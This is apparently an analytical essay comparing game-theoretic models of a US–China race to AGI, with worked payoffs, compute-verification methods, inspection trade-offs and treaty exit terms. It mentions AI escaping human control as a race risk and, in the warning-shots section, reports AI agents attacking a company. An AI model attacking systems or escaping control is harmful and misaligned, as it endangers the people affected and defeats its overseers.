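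In this model, however, greater danger makes a deal possible but doesn't guarantee it. A country whose rival is accelerating gets 30 by accelerating too and only 6 by holding back. Mutual acceleration is therefore just as stable as mutual restraint, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. This restraint also differs from a treaty that preserves the balance of power, because the two countries have only agreed to race carefully, and one of them still wins.

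Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. This can sustain restraint even where a single choice would produce a prisoner's dilemma. In the example with c = 10, accelerating alone is worth 14 more than restraint. Suppose each country commits to one pace for the whole race and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round. Restraint holds if a country earns at least 1.6 more per round from it than from accelerating alone. If that chance is 50 per cent, the country must earn at least 14 more per round.

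It is hard to see why the slower country would earn more in the meantime. Restraint is more plausible if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. Under that threat, when AGI is far off, the countries only have to earn more from restraint than they would from mutual acceleration. Deals should therefore be easier to sustain early, but politicians also have the least reason to take an interest then.

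Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in a single round each side does best by sabotaging the other. New "wonder weapons", preemptive strikes and even repeated play make the contest less stable, whereas repeated play can help in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Cooperation to stop the technology spreading becomes possible once Root's model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and AI with the wrong goals.

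In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, even an enormous shared danger deters nobody. Deploying AGI costs I. It works safely with probability π and then wins a prize V for whoever deployed it. If it goes wrong, both sides suffer D. Deploying first is therefore worth

πV − (1 − π)D − I

and letting the rival deploy first is worth

−(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. The country deploys if πV is greater than I, however large D is.

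Suppose that π is 0.5, I is 1, D is 100 and V is 50. Deploying first is worth 25 − 50 − 1 = −26 and coming second is worth −50, so a rational country deploys even though it expects a net loss. It would expect a net gain only if the prize, V, were above 102, but it deploys whenever V is above 2. The paper calls the range from 2 to 102 the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times worse (D = 1,000), the top of the range would rise to 1,002 and the bottom would stay at 2.

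Neither country in this example can choose a world where neither deploys, which would be worth zero to both. The paper defends this by saying that it describes a race already under way, in which each country assumes its rival will accelerate, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe the decision to start one. But in Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries also lose c if either accelerates, so there too the danger doesn't affect the choice of a country that is sure its rival will race.

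What separates the models, then, is whether holding back would lead the rival to hold back. Adding this to Aarne and Petrie's inequality shows how much depends on it (the addition is again not theirs). Let h be the leader's estimate of the chance that the follower will keep to the limit, and suppose that a betrayed leader gets nothing. Signing pays when

h(1 − r) > qW(1 − p)

With W = 1.5, q = 0.75, no residual risk and a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader must be at least 79 per cent sure that the follower will keep to the limit. If the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent, 57 per cent confidence is enough. If the leader is certain that the follower will cheat, h is zero and only certain catastrophe would deter the leader from racing, which is close to the result in the suicide region. Greater fear of catastrophe can therefore make up for some distrust of the follower,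 but not complete distrust. A leader that could detect cheating in time would still gain something if the follower cheated, so it could sign with less confidence.

The cancellation also fails if a second racer adds to the danger, which Abraham and colleagues list as a possible change to their model. In the example, a country gains 24 by joining a race, so it should hold back, even if its rival is racing, when joining would add more than 24 to the expected damage. That seems quite possible, because two rushed projects create two chances for AI to escape control, and each side has less time for safety when the other is close behind.

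### Can fear of AI make a leader race harder?

In the suicide-region model, a leader that thinks itself more careful than its rival has an additional reason to deploy first. Suppose it believes its own AI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 per cent. With D at 100, deploying first has an extra value of 100 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 10, because it prevents the rival's more dangerous deployment. That exceeds the cost of deploying, so the leader would go ahead even if the prize were worthless. This motive grows with the severity of the catastrophe the leader fears.

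*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds such reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI. A leader's stated fear of catastrophe therefore doesn't reliably predict, on its own, whether they would accept a limit. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous in anyone's hands has reason to want a limit, while someone who thinks it is dangerous mainly in other people's hands has reason to hurry. A limit that verifiably stopped the rival would suit both, but a pause by the leader alone would suit only the first.

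The paper also suggests making the winner share. In the example, if the winner handed over about 49.5 per cent of the prize, neither side would deploy until deployment was worthwhile for both sides together. This has the same commitment problem, because a country that had just gained a decisive advantage would have to give away about half of the proceeds. Alternatively, developers could put down a deposit, which they would forfeit by deploying without a safety certificate. To remove the incentive completely, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which according to the paper nobody could pay, but a smaller deposit would still help.

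Verification would also help at first, because a leader that knew its rival was years behind could slow down. Later, though, a follower that could see the leader was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

The models also differ on the effect of "warning shots", smaller disasters that alert people to a larger danger. According to the suicide-region paper, these won't stop the race, because the winner still takes everything. In Aarne and Petrie's inequality, a warning shot that raises the leader's estimate of p makes a limit more attractive. The suicide-region paper points out that the race between the US and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of the danger. This is weak evidence that warning shots don't work, since governments may not have believed the researchers. The AI incidents of 2026, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging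 Face, are harder to dismiss than researchers' warnings.

### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

The models so far treat the value of winning and the risk of catastrophe as separate numbers. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two rise together. The case for racing has two premises: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them.

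One risk is that China takes preventive action, perhaps a cyberattack or a strike that it hopes to keep limited, and that this grows into a war. China might not act if it didn't grasp what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing either. America could also try to hide its progress, which would be difficult with a project that needs enormous data centres. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then America's lead would be too small for it to slow down for safety. America would also lose its lead if Chinese spies could steal the research, but keeping them out would make China more tempted to use force.

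Another danger is loss of control. To defeat every other army and every other AI system, superintelligence would have to improve so fast that nobody could catch up. That is also when researchers would have the least time to learn how to control it. Katzke and Futerman say loss of control is more likely if the advantage is decisive, but they don't say how likely it is.

The last risk is that power becomes concentrated at home. A company or agency that could overpower foreign armies could also overpower its own country's institutions. If the United States won, its democracy might not survive.

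If a racing country has an 80 per cent chance of getting past each of these dangers, it gets past all three about 51 per cent of the time, so p is 49 per cent. In the earlier table, a leader facing that risk accepts a limit if winning is worth 2, but not if it is worth 4. Katzke and Futerman can reach a firmer conclusion because they assume that states want security, not domination. This puts W close to 1, where even a small risk of catastrophe outweighs the gain. The assumption is suitable for an argument with people who say they would race only in self-defence, but much less so for one with a government that wants supremacy for its own sake. Concentrated power would also be a disaster for most citizens, but the people making the decision might not count it as a loss, because they might be the ones who ended up with the power.

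Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. In their illustration, both sides get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 11 per cent likely to do so. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But this conclusion is sensitive to the invented payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other would cooperate, and if it were worth more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

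They also give an example in which racing is rational. America believes that its own superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. So America builds. By the same logic, a deal would only need to bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent for America to hold back.

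*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, makes a similar argument but lists different risks: the United States could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or everyone could lose control of AI. The paper is more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that war would break out, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a rival's programme, and bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres would be extremely dangerous. But it also notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a state might do so again if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively.

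One good reply to both papers is the familiar doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. The triple-risk paper reports Fearon's more recent view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. If so, there would be less to win, but also less reason for a preventive war.

Aschenbrenner made a harder argument to answer in 2024, that a comfortable lead would let America "cash in" part of it on safety. If so, p isn't fixed, because the leader can reduce it by giving up some of its lead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that W is 1.5 and a leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, with a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. Racing is worth 0.9 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 0.945, so the leader should accept a perfectly safe limit, which is worth 1. If slowing down cuts its chance of winning to 80 per cent and the risk of catastrophe to 15 per cent, racing is worth 0.8 ×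 1.5 × 0.85 = 1.02, and it should refuse the limit. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this weakness in their model.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that Aschenbrenner assumes too much: that China wouldn't strike before America finished, that America could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm, and that the American government would choose to use its lead for safety. According to the paper, the Trump administration, which has announced that it wants "global AI dominance", shows little sign of making that choice. This last objection is strong against the present government, but it wouldn't apply to a more careful one.

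The paper also argues that China's public statements and actions give reason to doubt that it is racing to superintelligence, and that much of the talk of a race comes from American companies that benefit from it. America's behaviour is inconsistent, since it has repeatedly relaxed its controls on selling advanced chips to China. If the paper is right, American decision-makers may be underestimating h, the chance that China would keep to a limit, and so refusing deals that would serve them well.

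Other writers propose ways to reduce the danger without choosing between a race and a treaty. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would concentrate on surviving the transition, for example by preparing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win or restricting the pace. The triple-risk paper recommends that countries share solutions to the alignment problem, much as America told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

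Such measures are probably worth taking with or without a treaty. But the safer they make a race, the lower p is and the less reason a leader has to accept a limit. The effect on residual risk, r, is harder to judge. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) includes a debate over whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the uncertain period before AGI. A limit would prolong that period, so if the uncertainty causes wars, some of the danger of war should be counted in r as well as in p.

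### Do decision-makers behave as the models predict?

Simulation games offer a little evidence. Katzke and Futerman cite a game about an AI race that Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and others described in 2024. Players whose countries had fallen behind regularly went to war with the leader. The game's designers say a state in that position would feel justified in attacking unless a treaty already protected its independence after the breakthrough. This result supports the warning that racing leads to war, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that rational states would see the danger and cooperate, because players who could see it still fought. It also suggests that a follower may want the deal to include a promise of independence as well as a cap on training.

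RAND ran a scenario called "Robot Insurgency" four times, each time with different participants, who played senior members of an American president's national security team. Someone playing the National Security Adviser led the discussion. In the first round, they had to recommend a response to a huge cyberattack that the government was struggling to trace. The second round was set about a week later.

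This design bears on how decision-makers estimate the risk. A team that blamed runaway AI for the attack would have reason to raise p, which favours a limit, while one that blamed China would have reason to lower h, which favours racing. The same attack could therefore push governments in opposite directions. But four runs of one scenario can't show how much risk would make a president sign a limit. Testing that would require offering many teams the same limit and varying only the danger their advisers reported.

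Racing when no deal is on offer reveals little about whether a leader would accept a limit. Some executives keep building AI that they fear, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom the triple-risk paper quotes, expect that officials might also accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. In the models by Abraham and colleagues and in the suicide-region paper, however, players who expect the other side to race will race too, even if they would much prefer mutual restraint. Better evidence would be how a leader responds to a specific, checkable offer, and whether their interest grows when their estimate of the danger rises but their opinion of their rival stays the same.

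## How much verification does a limit need, and what may it cost?

When an interviewer asked JD Vance, the American vice president, whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes his answer as an example of a problem that verification could solve. Monitors would have to catch cheating reliably enough that neither government expected to gain from it. Both governments would also have to accept the expense of the monitoring and the secrets it would reveal.

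### How could one side check the other?

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. A computation leaves no such trace, so an inspector in a data centre can count the chips but can't see what they did last month. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification into checking that declared chips do what their owner claims and checking that nobody has undeclared ones.

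Counting declared chips is the easier part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says inspectors could start at once if governments let them in. They would visit data centres, count the chips and put up cameras to make sure none were removed.

Undeclared chips are harder to find. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through their narrow supply chain than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. There is also little evidence that monitors could find a hidden site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) bases its figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents for a detectable site on only one analysis, and acknowledges that active concealment needs more study. At full capacity, 10,000 H100s would take a little over a day to perform the 10²⁴ operations that the MIRI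 draft treaty allows. They would take almost four months to reach a cap a hundred times higher, which would give monitors far more time to find them.

Chips could also report their location. A chip would exchange messages with servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its answers, so chips would first need better protection against tampering.

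An operator could log every job to show what its declared chips are doing. The other side would rerun a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both trusted, check whether the results matched, and add up the hours. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified jobs account for 7.1 million, the remaining 100,000 chip-hours allow at most about 3.6 × 10²³ operations. That is below the draft treaty's cap, although three such months would exceed it. The method also depends on the shared data centre, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

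Another approach is to restrict the hardware. Engineers could connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

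A more ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip. It would check the chip's work against agreed rules, block anything forbidden and disable the chip if someone tampered with it. Ammann, who helped develop the proposal, believes it is feasible. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

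The oldest verification methods rely on people. Staff could report violations, inspectors could interview them, and intelligence agencies could spy. Baker and colleagues think governments could have these methods ready soonest, but can't say how well they would work. That depends largely on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. Katzke and Futerman also expect a secret project's enormous data centres, energy use, supply chains and research activity to reveal it.

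A government that signed a limit tomorrow could verify it with chip counts, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Scher and Thiergart say that most other methods need years of research, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably evade the hardware-based ones until that research is done. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check a ban on research, which is a separate problem, and acknowledges that publishing them may help evaders. Until the other methods are ready, inspectors can make up for much of the missing technology by visiting more sites and seeing more at each one, if governments let them.

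### How likely must monitors be to catch a cheat?

Nuclear inspectors can decide how often to visit by estimating how quickly a country could produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse doubt that anyone can do the same for AI, because new capabilities can appear unexpectedly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) attempts a similar calculation for AI with assumed numbers.

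Gan, an economist, models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. They agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months but to continue safety research. If the follower secretly starts again, the leader must detect this and respond before the follower reaches the level at which the leader stopped. The leader has 12 months to do so at first, twice as long as its lead, because the follower makes most of its progress (81 per cent at the start) by picking up the leader's methods and has less to pick up as the gap closes. The six and 12 months come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the 81 per cent follows from the model.

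In the example, each country values its survival at 1 and strategic control at another 4. They share control equally unless one of them breaks out successfully and takes it all. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. These assumptions give four payoffs:

| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
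|---|---|---|
| Both countries cooperate | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A country breaks out and its rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while its rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, advancing pays better whatever the rival does (3.2 against 2.5, or 1.0 against 0.6), so both countries race and get 1.0.

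Now suppose that monitors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that they miss it throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw). If they miss it, the cheat gets 3.2. If they find it in time, the rival restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + (3.2 − 1.0) × e^(−mw)

which is the same as

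m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w ≈ 0.383 / w

This is the floor on monitoring, and it rises as the window shrinks. There is also a ceiling, because monitoring costs money. Cooperation gives each country 1.5 more than a race does (2.5 − 1.0). Gan assumes that each country pays 27 per unit of m, so neither will agree to more than

m = 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.0556

A deal is possible only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling. The floor, 0.383/w, equals the ceiling, 0.0556, when the window w is 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating outweighs the benefit of the deal.

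There is room to spare at the start. A 12-month window requires 0.0319 findings a month, which takes 0.86 from each country and leaves it with 1.64.

### Why would the deal run out of time?

The pause in Gan's example stops capability research but not data centre construction. Computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the deal after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
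|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the deal is no longer viable. At month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would be so burdensome that both countries would do better by racing. The leader still has the same lead as when it signed, so a government that tracked only the capability gap would miss the change.

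The price of monitoring greatly affects how long a deal stays viable. At half the price, a window of 3.45 months is enough, and the deal remains viable until month 31.8. The calculation stops there because so little of the 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up. At twice the price, the countries can't make a deal because they need a window of 13.79 months, which is longer than they ever have.

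Slow responses also shorten the deal. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme, the deal lasts only until month 14.8, and if it needs two, until month 10.9. If computing power grows faster, doubling every three months, the deal also ends in month 10.9. But the two sides could agree to do equal amounts of safety research and verify that as well. Gan estimates that this would lower the risk of catastrophe under the deal from 10 to 6.8 per cent and keep the deal viable until month 25.5.

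Rivals with more equal computing power have less time before the follower catches up. A follower that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so no deal could begin at Gan's original price, but one could at half that price.

Chip tracking might slow the whole process. The window shrinks as the computing power available to a secret programme grows, and that growth needn't match growth in declared data centres. If inspectors kept the hidden stock of chips from growing, the window would shrink more slowly or not at all, unless a government seized its declared data centres, which the other side would probably notice. But a small hidden stock could still be dangerous. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research goes only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would allow. That is not far above the 0.1 to 1.4 per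 cent of the world total that the Plan A team thinks China could divert.

### How much weight can Gan's numbers bear?

Gan presents the dates as consequences of the chosen inputs, not as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and the price of 27 is just as arbitrary. Nobody knows what it would cost to raise the chance of detecting a secret training programme by a given amount.

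As in the model by Abraham and colleagues, racing by both sides remains a stable outcome, or equilibrium, even after they sign a deal. A deal that meets Gan's conditions can therefore still fail if the governments don't expect each other to keep it.

Many leaders would probably find the minimum level of monitoring too low. At that level, a breakout would still have about a 68 per cent chance of success (1.5/2.2), and at the start of the pause monitors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme. A 32 per cent chance of getting caught is enough to deter a country that cares only about its average payoff, because getting caught cuts that payoff from 3.2 to 1.0, but a president who had to explain the arrangement to Congress might want better odds. By the same formula, a 90 per cent chance of catching a cheat within the first 12-month window would cost each country about 5.2, more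 than three times what it gains from the deal. Even if each country spent its entire gain on monitoring, the chance of catching a cheat in time would be only about 49 per cent. They could afford a 90 per cent chance only if monitoring cost less than a third of Gan's price.

A more dangerous race makes a limit more attractive, as in Aarne and Petrie's model, but it can also make the limit harder to enforce. In Gan's deal, the leader deters cheating by threatening to return to racing, which it won't do if racing is too dangerous. Gan reruns the example with risks taken from the underlying scenario, an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3 per cent under the full pause. At first, the leader would rather let the follower break out than race, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. By month 6.1, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable,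 and the deal is viable until month 10.4. When a race carries only a 28 per cent risk, the threat is believable from the beginning, but cooperation is worth so little that the deal is viable for only a few days.

The model also assumes that the leader loses decisively if the follower reaches the leader's frozen level. But in the same simulation, the leader would still be the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, even if the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months. A leader could therefore tolerate that breakout if it cared only about finishing first, but not if it feared what the follower might do with a temporary lead.

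Gan derives only the follower's opportunities to cheat and assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the deal may end at month 12.4, and the leader's temptation to cheat could be the cause.

### What would inspection give away?

Gan's price for monitoring includes the resources monitoring uses, but not the harm done by what it reveals. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this harm matters much more, and that inspectors usually cost a negligible amount compared with an arms race. If that is also true of AI, the expense of monitoring will seldom prevent a deal.

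A state could remove its rivals' fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. States refuse because the inspectors would also learn where the state is weak. Fear of cheating alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why rivals so rarely limit their weapons.

In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Monitoring has to be intrusive enough that arming in secret isn't worthwhile. But it mustn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the deal. Suppose that deterring a violation takes a 60 per cent chance of detection, but inspections that gave more than a 40 per cent chance would make an attack tempting. No level of inspection meets both requirements, so the states can't make a deal, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

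Two kinds of deal avoid the problem. If spies and satellites can reveal enough from outside, no inspectors need to enter. If inspectors would learn nothing useful beyond whether the state was complying, the state has no reason to keep them out. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that in the second case a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see a violation at once and could respond as well as it could have without a deal. This argument is less convincing for AI, because a leader that has paused its research may need time to restart. In Gan's example, a delay of one month makes the deal fail four months earlier.

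The treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit the theory well. The great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Such inspections were possible, since the Allies had carried them out in defeated Germany. Britain opposed them elsewhere because inspectors would have seen how far its stocks of war material had fallen. The minister in charge of the navy called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government worried that France would lose faith in Britain's promise to defend it. The United States didn't want Japan to learn about its defences in the Philippines through inspections.

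Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 is a more dramatic case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The Iraqi agency that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived. He had good reason to fear that inspections would endanger him, because the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. American or Chinese officials could make the same mistake about a rival that kept inspectors out of a data centre.

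The Iraqi case is less clear-cut than this suggests, because Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman report a similar pattern in the Cold War, when the superpowers mostly limited weapons that they could count from outside. The arms races they examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which makes the cases important but doesn't show that fear of inspection caused that much of the spending. Other scholars put more of the blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks object to treaties largely because no safe level of inspection would satisfy them.

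A large data centre is hard to hide, like a battleship, but it can also change uses, like an aircraft factory. The same chips can serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma of states that want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. A limit on training lets the civilian uses continue, but somebody then has to check what the chips are doing.

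If the leader opened its data centres to inspectors, it could expose the algorithms and trained models that make up much of its lead. In Gan's model, halving the speed at which the follower picks up the leader's methods extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Leaks would have the opposite effect, so careless inspection could shorten the response window it was meant to protect. The follower may worry more about sabotage or air strikes, since an attacker could use a complete list of its data centres to choose targets.

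### Could the checks keep secrets?

An inspector who reported only whether a state was complying would remove most of the problem. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral third party for this role, but both sides would have to trust it, and the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not.

A device might be easier to trust than a person. A FlexHEG could check a chip's work on the spot without sending details of it to anyone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that this could make oversight more private and more multilateral. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, let someone prove a claim, such as that a model meets an agreed safety standard, without revealing anything else. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse say that these proofs still take too much computation for all but narrow uses in AI.

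Arms control has produced similar tools. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) reviews methods for showing that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design, although many of these need special equipment and rely on measurements taken only once. A simpler device helped with the 1987 American–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It was an American sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left a factory without revealing the details of permitted ones. Both governments had balked at letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, and Coe and Vaynman credit the treaty partly to this narrower kind of inspection.

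These methods would help most with the leader's fear of losing its algorithms. They would do less for a follower that feared an attack, because the other side would still need to know roughly where the chips were. The device itself would also give both sides a new reason to worry. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with checks that rely on features built into chips. China, for instance, might suspect that an American-designed chip contained a back door.

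A processor that can block forbidden work could also shut down a rival's AI if one government controlled its rules. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose publishing the whole design and requiring several parties to approve each update. One reader asked them, "If you were Xi, would you accept this solution?" An American president might have similar doubts about a system that gave China a say over what American chips could do.

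### How could a signatory get out?

A leader will find it easier to sign a limit that it can leave, but proposals for AI treaties have given exit terms little attention, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. None of the earlier arms and environmental treaties he surveys sets criteria for deciding that the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. Their exit terms mostly cover what happens when a state wants to leave before then.

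Finke considers an agreement, signed by the NATO countries and China, to cap training compute much as the MIRI draft would. He recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to raise the cap, taking account of rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The signatories would have to approve the organisation's conditions for raising it. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the deal by two years or let it end.

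A signatory could also withdraw early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The emergency Finke has in mind is that a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, acquires enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories that gave notice when building began would be free to respond by the time it finished. The notice period is fairly short compared with those in other treaties, and would fall at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements that Finke cites.

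If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Such clauses have caused trouble before, as when North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But he expects governments to want a way out because their views of AI may change quickly, and he thinks a government that feels trapped is more likely to cheat.

A four-month notice period may be too long if the danger comes from another signatory. By month 31.8 of Gan's pause, a secret programme could catch up in about 4.2 months. A follower that gave notice at that point and secretly restarted the same day could almost catch up while the leader was still waiting out the notice period. The treaty could prevent this by letting the other side resume as soon as anyone gave notice, or by requiring inspections until the notice period ended.

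A fixed term creates a different problem. Finke warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to speed up, and that lobbyists would know when to press governments not to renew it. The leader could also block an extension, since extending the deal requires agreement. That makes signing less risky for the leader but gives the follower less reason to rely on the deal. A follower that expected the leader to spend five years preparing for the next race would probably want a longer term, or a limit on new data centres while the deal lasted.

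## How do the size of the lead and the rival's power to strike back change the choice?

The leader's chance of winning the race, and the harm it could suffer in winning, depend on the follower. A follower close behind might overtake the leader, and one falling far behind might attack while it still can.

### Does a bigger lead make a deal easier?

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that rivals only sometimes stop racing when one of them is far ahead. In the paper's model, two states decide each round whether to fund AI research. Research can produce discoveries, which are useful at once, and accidents, which harm both states. Any discovery may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race with a lasting prize for the winner and a lasting loss for the other side.

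Stafford and Trager look for a deal in which the follower stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the follower keeps learning but stays the same distance behind. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on.

In one example, a round of research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the transformative one. The winner gains as much per round as a round of research costs, and the loser loses four times that amount per round.

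| How far behind the follower is | Does the follower accept? | Does the leader accept? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | No, it could still overtake | Yes |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | Yes | No, it would probably win anyway |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it appears when the stakes are high and the everyday benefits of AI are moderate. If those benefits are small, a distant follower drops out on its own, and if they are very large, no deal is possible whatever the gap. China would hardly abandon AI research just because it was behind, so the small-benefits case seems the least relevant.

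Surprisingly, higher stakes make the leader more willing to accept a deal in Stafford and Trager's model. If losing is only as bad as paying for a round of research, the leader refuses at every distance because it has too little to fear from a race. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a more valuable victory makes a limit harder to accept. The leader also gives up different things in the two deals. Aarne and Petrie's deal preserves the balance of power, while Stafford and Trager's lets the leader reach transformative AI first.

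Stafford and Trager's deal restrains only the follower. For a treaty that binds both sides, it supports only the narrower conclusion that as the lead grows, the leader becomes less interested in bargaining and the follower more interested. Their paper is also a draft that they labelled preliminary, and they worked out the conditions for the Goldilocks effect partly from numerical examples.

### Why share technology instead of paying?

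If the leader paid the follower to stop racing, the follower would fall further behind with every discovery the leader made. Once the follower was too far behind for racing to be worthwhile, the leader would have no reason to keep paying.

Suppose this happens at a gap of five discoveries. At a gap of four, the follower knows the next discovery will end the payments, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at four. The follower then has reason to start racing at three, and the same logic applies at each smaller gap, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the follower close enough to threaten a race. In the model, sharing works and payments fail if discoveries come quickly but the transformative one is probably far off.

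The deal can also hold when monitoring is poor. A follower that could do research in secret would sometimes choose not to, because it already gets the leader's older discoveries and an accident might expose its secret work.

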